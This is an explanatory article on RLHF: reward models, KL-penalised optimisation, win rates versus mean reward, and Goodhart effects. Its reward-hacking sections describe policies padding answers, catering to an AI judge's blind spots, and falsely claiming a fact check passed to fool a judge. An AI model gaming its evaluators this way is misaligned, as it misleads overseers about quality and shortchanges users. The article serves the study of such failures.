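# Reward gains and human preference in RLHF: reward hacking, win rates and the choice of evaluator

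## How preference training works and how its results are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model predicts raters would prefer. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most readers can tell which of two summaries they prefer, but few could state a rule for choosing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release and now treats it as one component of post-training, the group of methods that turn a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant.

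What training raises is a prediction of approval. Approval itself may or may not follow, so researchers measure the two separately.

### One post through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date the next day and asks for tips. He and his date plan to cycle to the beach, half an hour away. The model receives the post as its prompt and should respond with a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

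A model pretrained only on web text does not reliably answer requests. When Lambert gives a base model an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it adds the name and then continues with scraps of unrelated web pages. The pipeline therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. For the beach post, the fine-tuned model wrote that the poster was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days before, and asked what to bring. A frozen copy of this model usually becomes the *reference policy*, and researchers measure all later drift from it. The model that continues to be trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

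The next step is to collect comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, including the fine-tuned model and the poster's own summary, and hired labellers to pick the better of two, based on how faithfully each conveyed the post to someone who could not read it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Its labellers ranked four to nine answers at once, which sped up this step by yielding 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

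A *reward model* then learns from the pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater picks answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

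and training minimises the negative log of the probability given to the choices that raters actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose a labeller prefers the machine's summary of the beach post to the poster's own, and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the model's weights would be larger.

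In the last step the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, measured in nats. It penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy loses 0.23 of a reward point. In practice, developers apply the penalty token by token, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the sort the reward model was trained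 on.

After this step, the summary of the beach post mentioned the first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. It covered more of the post than the fine-tuned model's summary and was also longer.

### How different methods press on the reward

The best-known algorithm for the last step is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It samples answers, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, and limits how far any one update can move the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) distinguishes this limit from the KL penalty in RLHF, which restrains the policy's total distance from the reference policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws several answers to the same prompt and pushes the policy towards those that beat their group's average. That average replaces the additional network PPO needs to estimate the expected reward.

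DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the policy without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO uses this scaled log-ratio as the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy to the preference pairs.

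Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. The drift from the original policy, measured by KL divergence, is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to plot best-of-*n* and PPO on the same axis, but they warn that the two methods use KL so differently that equal KL does not mean equal optimisation.

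Whatever the method, training maximises a number called the *proxy reward*. The reward model, judge or grader that produces this number is the *training evaluator*. In many current systems it is an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the mathematics stays the same when AI judges replace annotators, but the policy is now trained towards one model's approximation of human values and can learn to cater to that model's blind spots. A *rubric reward* comes from a grader that checks the answer against a written list. For the beach post, the list might require the summary to mention a first date, mention the beach, ask for tips and stay under the length limit. A garbled summary that meets all four requirements would score as high as a well-written one.

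### What a reward score means

A reward of 2.3 has no meaning by itself. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the prediction. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt, without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. A reward model can therefore give every summary of the beach post about 5 and every summary of a news story 1, and this difference doesn't show which set of summaries is better. Rewards are comparable between responses to the same prompt. Average rewards are also comparable between two policies if both answer the same prompts, because the arbitrary amounts then cancel.

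Researchers set the zero point for reward scores by different conventions. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues used their labellers' demonstration answers as the baseline, and Gao and colleagues used the initial policy. A score of 1 therefore means an improvement on the initial policy in Gao and colleagues' paper, but in the other two it means an improvement on human writing, which is a much stronger claim.

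The size of a unit of reward also varies. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write the Bradley–Terry model with an explicit noise scale that divides the difference between rewards before the logistic function is applied. Multiplying every reward and the noise scale by ten leaves the probabilities of the raters' choices unchanged. The usual loss sets the noise scale to one, so in principle a one-point lead always means the same odds. Fitted models depart from this, with some spreading their scores widely and others bunching them together. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on labels that always favoured the better-scoring answer, however narrow the margin, and had to rescale the scores afterwards to make them comparable. The unit also matters in training, because the best policy depends on $r/\beta$. Doubling all the rewards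 has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 may constrain the policy more in one paper than in another.

### What a win rate needs

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers the policy's answer to a named opponent's answer. It is easier to interpret than a reward because it has a natural midpoint at 50%, but it depends on four choices.

A model's win rate depends heavily on its opponent. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but preferred the same model to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt in 71%. For most of their charts, Ouyang and colleagues used their largest supervised model as a fixed opponent because its quality was near the middle of the range.

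The choice of prompts can also favour one model. Customers had written many of the test prompts for InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly.

A win rate depends on how the analyst counts ties. In a hundred comparisons with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, the win rate is 40% if a tie counts as no win, 55% if it counts as half a win, and 57% if ties are left out.

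Preferences have to come from an evaluator, which may be a person or a model. Human evaluators disagree. Pairs of labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. They also respond to features that may have little to do with quality, such as length. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger model to human-written ones, but the model had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered its win rate by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Whether this correction is fair depends on whether the extra words were useful, which the win rate doesn't measure.

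Whether an evaluator was used in training matters as much as what it prefers. A *held-out evaluator* is a person, reward model or judge whose scores were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labellers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers whose choices had been used to train it. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, describes how Anthropic held out a reward model by splitting a set of preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, optimising a policy against one of them and scoring the policy with both.

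Human labels are expensive, so some experiments replace people with a model. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label the comparisons that trained smaller reward models. A score used as the truth in this way is called the *gold reward*. Aouad and colleagues did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers can then check every answer against the gold reward at almost no cost, though it is still only a model's estimate of what people prefer.

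### Three gaps

Preference training aims to improve preference-alignment quality, the extent to which the policy gives the answers that the people concerned would prefer. Nobody can observe this quality directly. When measurements of it are disappointing, people tend to call the model "misaligned", a word that covers at least three different failures.

The proxy reward may mispredict the raters' choices. InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of the labellers who had trained them about 72% of the time, close to the rate at which those labellers matched each other. The gap between the reward models and the labellers is therefore probably small on ordinary answers. But the 72% figure was measured on answers collected for comparison, whereas optimisation favours the answers that score highest, including those that score highest by mistake. To measure the gap after optimisation, researchers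 have to ask the same raters to judge the optimised policy's answers.

Evaluators may also disagree with one another, so a reward model that perfectly copies one of them may not match the rest. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labellers liked the summaries but researchers thought they were fairly poor. They responded by giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, after which labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. Instructions can also create disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A policy could score worse in such an evaluation simply because the criteria had changed.

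What raters approve can also differ from what serves them or the eventual user. A rater who does not check a confidently stated date or dosage may approve a wrong one. InstructGPT's labellers had not written the prompts they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller might misread what the user wanted. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore calls preference data itself "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". Collecting more preference data of the same kind will not correct this, because raters will repeat the same oversights. Evidence of the difference has to come from outside the comparisons, for instance from checking the facts or finding out whether the advice worked.

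### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. Its reward model was trained on ratings from people who, on average, preferred fuller answers; according to Lambert's lecture, users tend to read length as thoroughness. Early in training, the chatbot adds that the water should already be boiling and that cold water afterwards stops the cooking, which helps the user and raises the score. Later it adds a compliment on the question, a paragraph about the popularity of eggs, and a restatement of the cooking time, which raise the score again without helping the user.

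The compliment and the restatement are *reward hacking* because they earn the policy proxy reward without making the answer better. This is true from the first point they earn, even while the useful additions are still improving the answer as a whole. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training that begins when the padding outweighs the improvements. Raters then like each new version less than the last, while the proxy reward continues to rise. A training run can include plenty of reward hacking and end before it reaches that stage. Usage in the literature is looser. Aouad and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably, and Wang and colleagues speak of reward hacking only where the true objective gets worse.

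The KL penalty gives limited protection against padding. It heavily penalizes gibberish, because the reference policy would almost never write it, but the reference policy might well have written a compliment or a closing restatement anyway, so the trained policy can add these with little penalty.

Ordinary testing can also miss the problem. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old, so its padded answers will still score well if developers test it with the same reward model. A held-out evaluator is more likely to mark them down, provided that it does not also favour longer answers.

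## Why a gain in reward is not a gain in win rate

A policy can earn more reward and still lose more comparisons, even when its reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly. This is because mean reward depends on the size of the gain on every prompt, whereas each prompt adds at most one win to the win rate, however large the gain. Mistakes in the reward model are a separate problem that widens the difference.

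### Converting reward into wins

If a reward model fits the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a policy whose answer scores $D$ points above its opponent's wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-D})$. A lead of 1 point gives a win rate of 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. A policy that is already 4 points ahead can therefore gain less than two percentage points from any further reward. If the win rate stays flat late in training while reward rises, this may mean only that the policy already beats its opponent almost every time.

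Mean reward is a fair guide to the win rate as long as leads in reward stay small. A lead of 0.1 gives a win rate of 52.5%, and each further tenth of a point adds roughly another 2.5 percentage points. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as the raters' choices warrant, a reported lead of 1 gives a win rate of 62% instead of 73%.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, under Bradley–Terry, the policy's mean reward minus the opponent's is the average *log-odds* of winning, whereas the win rate is the average *probability* of winning. Raising the probability of winning from 98.2% to 99.3% therefore adds one point of reward, the same as raising it from 50% to 73%. They think this may be undesirable because it rewards a policy for perfecting answers that already win.

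### Uneven gains

Suppose training teaches a chatbot to write long, careful technical explanations. On a fifth of prompts, the technical ones, its answers now score 9 points above the reference policy's. On the rest the new style is slightly bloated and costs 1 point. Then

$$\text{mean gain} = 0.2\times 9 + 0.8\times(-1) = 1.0,$$

$$\text{win rate} = 0.2\times 0.9999 + 0.8\times 0.269 \approx 41.5\%.$$

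If every prompt had gained exactly 1 point, the mean gain would be the same but the win rate would be 73%. Mean reward can also fall while the win rate is above 50%. If four-fifths of prompts gain 1 point and the rest lose 9, mean reward falls by 1 and the win rate is 58.5%.

A nine-point lead is equivalent to odds of about 8,100 to 1, which no ordinary preference dataset could confirm. But smaller changes can also raise mean reward while leaving the win rate below 50%. If a fifth of prompts gain 3 points and the rest lose half a point, mean reward rises by 0.2 and the win rate is 49%. The win rate also depends on the evaluator's noise. Bradley–Terry raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, which gives the chatbot some wins on the prompts where it got worse. With a judge that always picks the higher-scoring answer, the chatbot's win rate in the first example would be 20%.

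A rise of 1 in mean reward doesn't by itself show whether the policy wins most of its comparisons. A paper could show this by also reporting the spread of gains or the share of prompts that improved, since the scores for each prompt are already available. Where a paper also has an independent measure of quality, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends reporting it separately from the proxy reward, because the gap between the two changes with the proxy's units and zero point.

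### One policy, two verdicts

So far the reward model has made no mistakes. Best-of-*n* is a convenient way to add them, because simple counting gives its win rate. Compare the answer it keeps with one fresh answer from the reference policy, and let the proxy reward decide the winner. All *n* + 1 answers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the top score. The kept answer loses only when the fresh one has it, so the win rate is

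$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or 94% for sixteen samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give this argument, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove the equality for scores that never tie.

The argument holds even if the scorer is poor. If a program converted the letters of each answer into an arbitrary number, the answers it selected would also have a 94% win rate by its own scores, but readers would prefer them half the time. A high win rate from the training evaluator therefore confirms that the optimisation worked, but is not evidence that the answers improved.

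The same ranking explains the KL formula for best-of-*n*. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of that answer by $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-*n* keeps, for which the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

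Both formulas assume that scores never tie and that no single answer is likely enough to turn up twice among the samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that when these conditions fail, the formulas are only upper limits. In their simplest example, the reference policy has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The KL divergence then never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however many samples best-of-*n* draws. The KL formula was also well above the true value for a prompt asking for the capital of France, which leaves a model little room to vary its answer. The formulas are good approximations for long, open-ended answers. If no answer has a probability above one in a thousand, then by their bound the win-rate formula is within one percentage point of the true value at *n* = 16.

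Now add a second evaluator, one that always prefers the answer of higher true quality. Suppose that proxy reward and true quality are jointly normal over the reference policy's answers, with a correlation of 0.5. The two then agree on two-thirds of random pairs, a little below the 72% at which InstructGPT's reward models matched their own labellers. The best proxy reward among sixteen answers lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Half of that lead carries over to true quality, a gain of 0.88 standard deviations. The second evaluator's win rate is

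$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho M}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2}}\right)\right] \approx 74\%,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $M$ is the highest of the *n* standardised proxy rewards, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The figures below are calculations from these assumptions, not measurements.

| Samples | KL (nats) | Win rate, proxy as judge | True gain (standard deviations) | Win rate, true quality as judge |
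|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.51 | 65% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 0.88 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 1.62 | 89% |

The same policy, answering the same prompts against the same opponent, wins 94% of comparisons when the proxy judges and 74% when another evaluator does. Both figures are calculated correctly, but only the first includes the advantage gained by selecting answers that the proxy happens to overrate.

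Gao and colleagues derive a general version of this model, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent normal noise. The expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in proxy reward, equal to the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance. In the example above, that fraction is a quarter, or a half when each score is measured in its own standard deviations. More selection therefore always raises the expected gold reward in this model, but by less than it raises the proxy reward. True quality can fall only if the errors are distributed differently.

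Wahi describes a production system whose explanations passed an AI judge 23.1% of the time before a prompt revision and 80.0% of the time after it. The pass rate rose because the explanations now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change.

### Opponents, ties and cycles

Even with a single evaluator, changing the opponent can reverse the ranking of two policies. The chatbot that gained 9 points on a fifth of prompts and lost 1 on the rest wins 41.5% of comparisons against the reference policy, so the reference policy looks better. But against a third model that scores 5 points higher than the reference policy on every prompt, the chatbot wins about 20% of comparisons, nearly all on technical prompts, and the reference policy wins 0.7%.

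This matters for benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which compare each model with a fixed, strong opponent. Policies with a few outstanding answers do relatively well against a strong opponent, while policies that rarely do badly do relatively well against a weak one. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that if Bradley–Terry holds, one policy has the highest win rate against every possible opponent. That policy gives the highest-reward answer to every prompt. Real policies fall short of it in different ways, so their ranking can still depend on the opponent.

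Ties matter most when the evaluator can give only a few different scores. A rubric with four equally weighted items allows only five totals, so many comparisons are ties. In Beirami and colleagues' two-answer example, best-of-*n* with many samples nearly always returns the better answer, while the reference policy returns it half the time. About half the comparisons are wins and the rest are ties, so the win rate can range from 50% to 100%, depending on how ties are counted.

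Cyclic preferences are harder to deal with because no reward can represent them. Suppose three raters judge answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. By symmetry, a Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs gives the answers the same score. A policy that switches from B to A then gains no reward, but it wins 67% of comparisons with the old policy and 33% of comparisons with C. A developer who tests each new version only against the last one could move from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and record a 67% win rate each time.

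*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also traces preference cycles to comparisons in which different attributes of the answers dominate, so a single rater may produce them. Pairwise data cannot distinguish these cycles from ones caused by disagreement between groups, because three groups with stable preferences and one indecisive population can produce identical data. According to the same review, telling the two apart requires rankings of at least three answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related result by Pukdee and colleagues, who split a preference model's excess error into two parts and attribute one to cycles in pooled preferences.

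In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues drop the single score and treat training as a game between two policies. They look for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the three-rater example, that policy gives A, B and C equally often.

### Making win rate the objective

If developers care about win rates, they could train for them directly. Azar and colleagues write a general objective that covers both choices:

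$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from a fixed opponent, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. Taking the log-odds for $\Psi$ gives ordinary RLHF, provided Bradley–Terry holds. Leaving the probability as it is makes the first term the win rate.

Their main argument for the second choice concerns small samples. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the dataset contains only three comparisons of the two. About half the time, all three will favour A. The log-odds of the preference in the data are then infinite, and the best policy never gives B, whatever the value of $\beta$. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy, which is also the opponent, gives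 A and B equally often, the best policy still gives B 38% of the time. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RLHF often avoids the problem, because its reward models underfit such data and their scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Azar and colleagues compared their own method, IPO, with DPO only on toy problems.

Zhang and Ranganath require any measure of a policy to meet two conditions. With one prompt and one answer from each side, the measure must rise with the probability that the policy's answer wins. Over many prompts and answers, it must weight each comparison by how often it occurs. They prove that only an average of $h(P)$ meets both conditions, where $P$ is the probability of winning and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Several common measures therefore fail, including the DPO loss, which can improve while the win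 rate falls, and accuracy on stored pairs of answers that the policy would rarely write.

But the theorem can't be used to choose between win rate and mean reward. Log-odds are a strictly increasing function of probability, so mean reward also meets both conditions whenever Bradley–Terry holds. The chatbot with uneven gains therefore gets worse under one permitted choice of $h$ and better under another. Zhang and Ranganath object to mean reward because real preferences may not fit Bradley–Terry. That is a good reason for caution, but it is a narrower claim than their subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate".

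Their experiments give little reason to expect an immediate practical gain either. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two dialogue datasets, and a judge model supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts. No choice of $h$ won consistently. On one dataset, ordinary RLHF reached win rates of 55% to 70% against the starting model, depending on $\beta$. Replacing the learned reward with the judge's exact preferences lowered the range to 42% to 55%. How well a run minimised its own training loss predicted its win rate better than its objective did. The model is small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

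A more modest argument for win rates is that they don't depend on units. Gui and colleagues show that maximising the win rate over the reference policy, for a given KL divergence, is the same as running RLHF with each reward replaced by its percentile among the reference policy's answers. Best-of-*n* comes within one percentage point of this optimum. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further and question whether a true numerical reward exists when raters only choose between answers. They prove that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is a near-optimal way of picking from samples for win rate, though Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal for expected reward.

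### Strength of preference and rare failures

The two results differ because a win rate doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on answers that are very rare under the reference policy but have a very high true reward. A policy that misses them loses a lot of expected reward but almost no win rate. For the same reason, a reward model can rank nearly all pairs correctly and still lead to a large loss of expected reward, as Sriraman and Block prove.

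Win rates can also hide rare disasters. A medical chatbot's new version might win 60% of comparisons on 99% of prompts because its tone is friendlier, but recommend a lethal dose on the remaining 1%. If it loses every comparison on those prompts, its win rate is 59.4%, compared with 60% without the lethal doses. Few evaluations are large enough to detect that difference. A percentile scale can also place a lethal answer and a merely clumsy one together at the bottom.

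Mean reward could reflect the harm if the penalty on 1% of prompts were large enough to outweigh the friendlier tone everywhere else, but a reward model trained on pairwise choices is unlikely to assign one that large. Bradley–Terry infers the size of a reward difference from how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, not from how much the difference matters. Raters may all reject an answer with a glaring typo, which produces a large difference in reward, but split evenly over a wrong dosage in fluent prose, which produces none. To make the reward reflect severity, developers have to collect judgements of severity, such as a clinician's rating of the harm each answer could do.

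## What theory predicts when an imperfect reward is pushed hard

A noisy reward model makes true quality lag behind proxy reward. Quality can also stop rising, or fall below where it started, while proxy reward keeps rising. The outcome depends less on the size of the reward model's errors than on which answers it scores wrongly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, on which DPO also relies, is

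$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

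The optimal policy therefore reweights the answers that the reference policy already gives. An answer that is *k* times rarer than another under the reference policy becomes equally likely if its reward is $\beta\log k$ higher. When $\beta$ is small, a very small difference in reward is enough.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable, which is 0.9 for the good answer, 0.6 for the mediocre one and 0.4 for the bad one. The reference policy gives the good and mediocre answers 49% of the time each and the bad answer 2% of the time. The proxy reward puts 60% of its weight on true quality and 40% on a spurious feature that raters happened to like, and the bad answer has a lot of this feature. The reward is 0.62 for the good answer, 0.48 for the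 mediocre one and 0.64 for the bad one, so the bad answer scores highest, 0.02 above the good one.

Ordinary checks would make this reward model look excellent. Over the reference policy's answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. It ranks 92% of pairs of different answers correctly, compared with about 72% for InstructGPT's reward models. Gans proves that the bad answer nevertheless takes over completely as $\beta$ approaches zero. Putting his numbers into the formula shows what happens on the way:

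| Policy | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Mean proxy reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

The bad answer starts out 24.5 times less likely than the good one. To become equally likely, it needs a reward lead of 0.32 at $\beta = 0.1$, far more than it has, but only 0.016 at $\beta = 0.005$. Quality peaks at about 0.86 when $\beta$ is near 0.035 and drops below its starting value when $\beta$ is less than about 0.008.

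The turning point has a simple description. Write $V$ for true quality and differentiate its mean with respect to $1/\beta$, which measures how hard the optimisation pushes:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(V, r).$$

The covariance is taken over the answers the policy gives at that point, not over the reference policy's answers. Quality rises as long as the better of these answers tend to score higher. In Gans's example, the mediocre answer accounts for most of the positive correlation because it is worse and lower-scoring than the good answer. Once optimisation has nearly eliminated the mediocre answer, the policy can gain more reward only by replacing good answers with bad ones. Aouad and colleagues cite a geometric account of the same reversal, in which optimisation pushes the policy to the edge of the space of possible policies, where the two rewards disagree.

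A correlation measured on the reference policy's answers therefore predicts only the first steps of optimisation.

### Four Goodhart effects

Researchers often call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant.

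*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, some of whom play badly. Similarly, part of the score of the highest-scoring answers is due to luck.

In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Raters who prefer 300 words to 100 might hate 3,000, but a reward model that was not trained on answers that long may still score longer answers higher. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the system's behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

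*Causal Goodhart* occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers that happen to be long. A reward model may then learn to reward length, which leads the policy to pad its answers. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, with the extra length failing to raise quality. But if readers dislike the padding, quality falls.

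*Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent that games the measure. For instance, a policy might learn to fool an AI judge by falsely stating that its answer has passed a fact check. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for stronger ones.

One behavior can involve several of these mechanisms. Padding may begin as causal Goodhart, while the extra words are harmless, and become extremal Goodhart once answers grow longer than any in the preference data.

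### Why ordinary noise only slows improvement

The regressional case can be worked out exactly when quality and error are normally distributed. Let the proxy reward be $U = V + Z$, where the error $Z$ is independent of quality $V$ and both have mean zero. Split quality into a part that moves with the proxy and a remainder:

$$V = kU + W.$$

Choose $k$ so that $W$ is uncorrelated with $U$. Since $V$ and $Z$ are independent, $\mathrm{Cov}(V,U) = \mathrm{Var}(V)$, and therefore

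$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent. Knowing an answer's proxy reward thus gives no information about $W$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = k\,u.$$

This $k$ is the fixed fraction in Gao and colleagues' noise model. It applies to both best-of-*n* and exponential reweighting, because both choose among the reference policy's answers by proxy reward alone. Since $k$ is never negative, this kind of error cannot make quality fall.

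For the KL-penalised optimum, the conclusion doesn't require normal distributions. Gans derives how the optimum reweights quality when the reward has a spurious part. With the reward written as $V + Z$, the probability of quality $v$ is multiplied by

$$e^{v/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{Z/\beta}\mid V=v\big]$$

and then normalised. If the error is independent of quality, the second factor is the same for every $v$ and cancels. The remaining factor, $e^{v/\beta}$, is what a perfect reward would have given. At a given $\beta$, then, independent noise doesn't reduce the gain in quality at all. It makes the policy drift further for the same gain, because the policy also collects lucky answers. In the normal case, noise that doubles the variance of the proxy also doubles the KL divergence.

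This argument fails if the second factor is infinite, which happens when very large errors are too common, or if it varies with quality.

### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose quality is normally distributed, and one answer in a thousand triggers a glitch in the reward model that adds a huge, random amount to its score. Good and bad answers are equally likely to trigger it. If best-of-*n* draws no glitched answers, it returns the best answer in the sample. Otherwise, it returns the answer with the largest glitch, whose expected quality is average. The mean gain in quality rises from 1.5 standard deviations with ten samples to 2.3 with a hundred, then falls to 1.2 with a thousand and practically zero with ten thousand.

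Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result for answers selected because their proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the mean quality of the selected answers returns to the reference policy's average, so the benefit of optimisation disappears but quality ends up no lower than it began. The proof assumes that the proxy's error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It also assumes that quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

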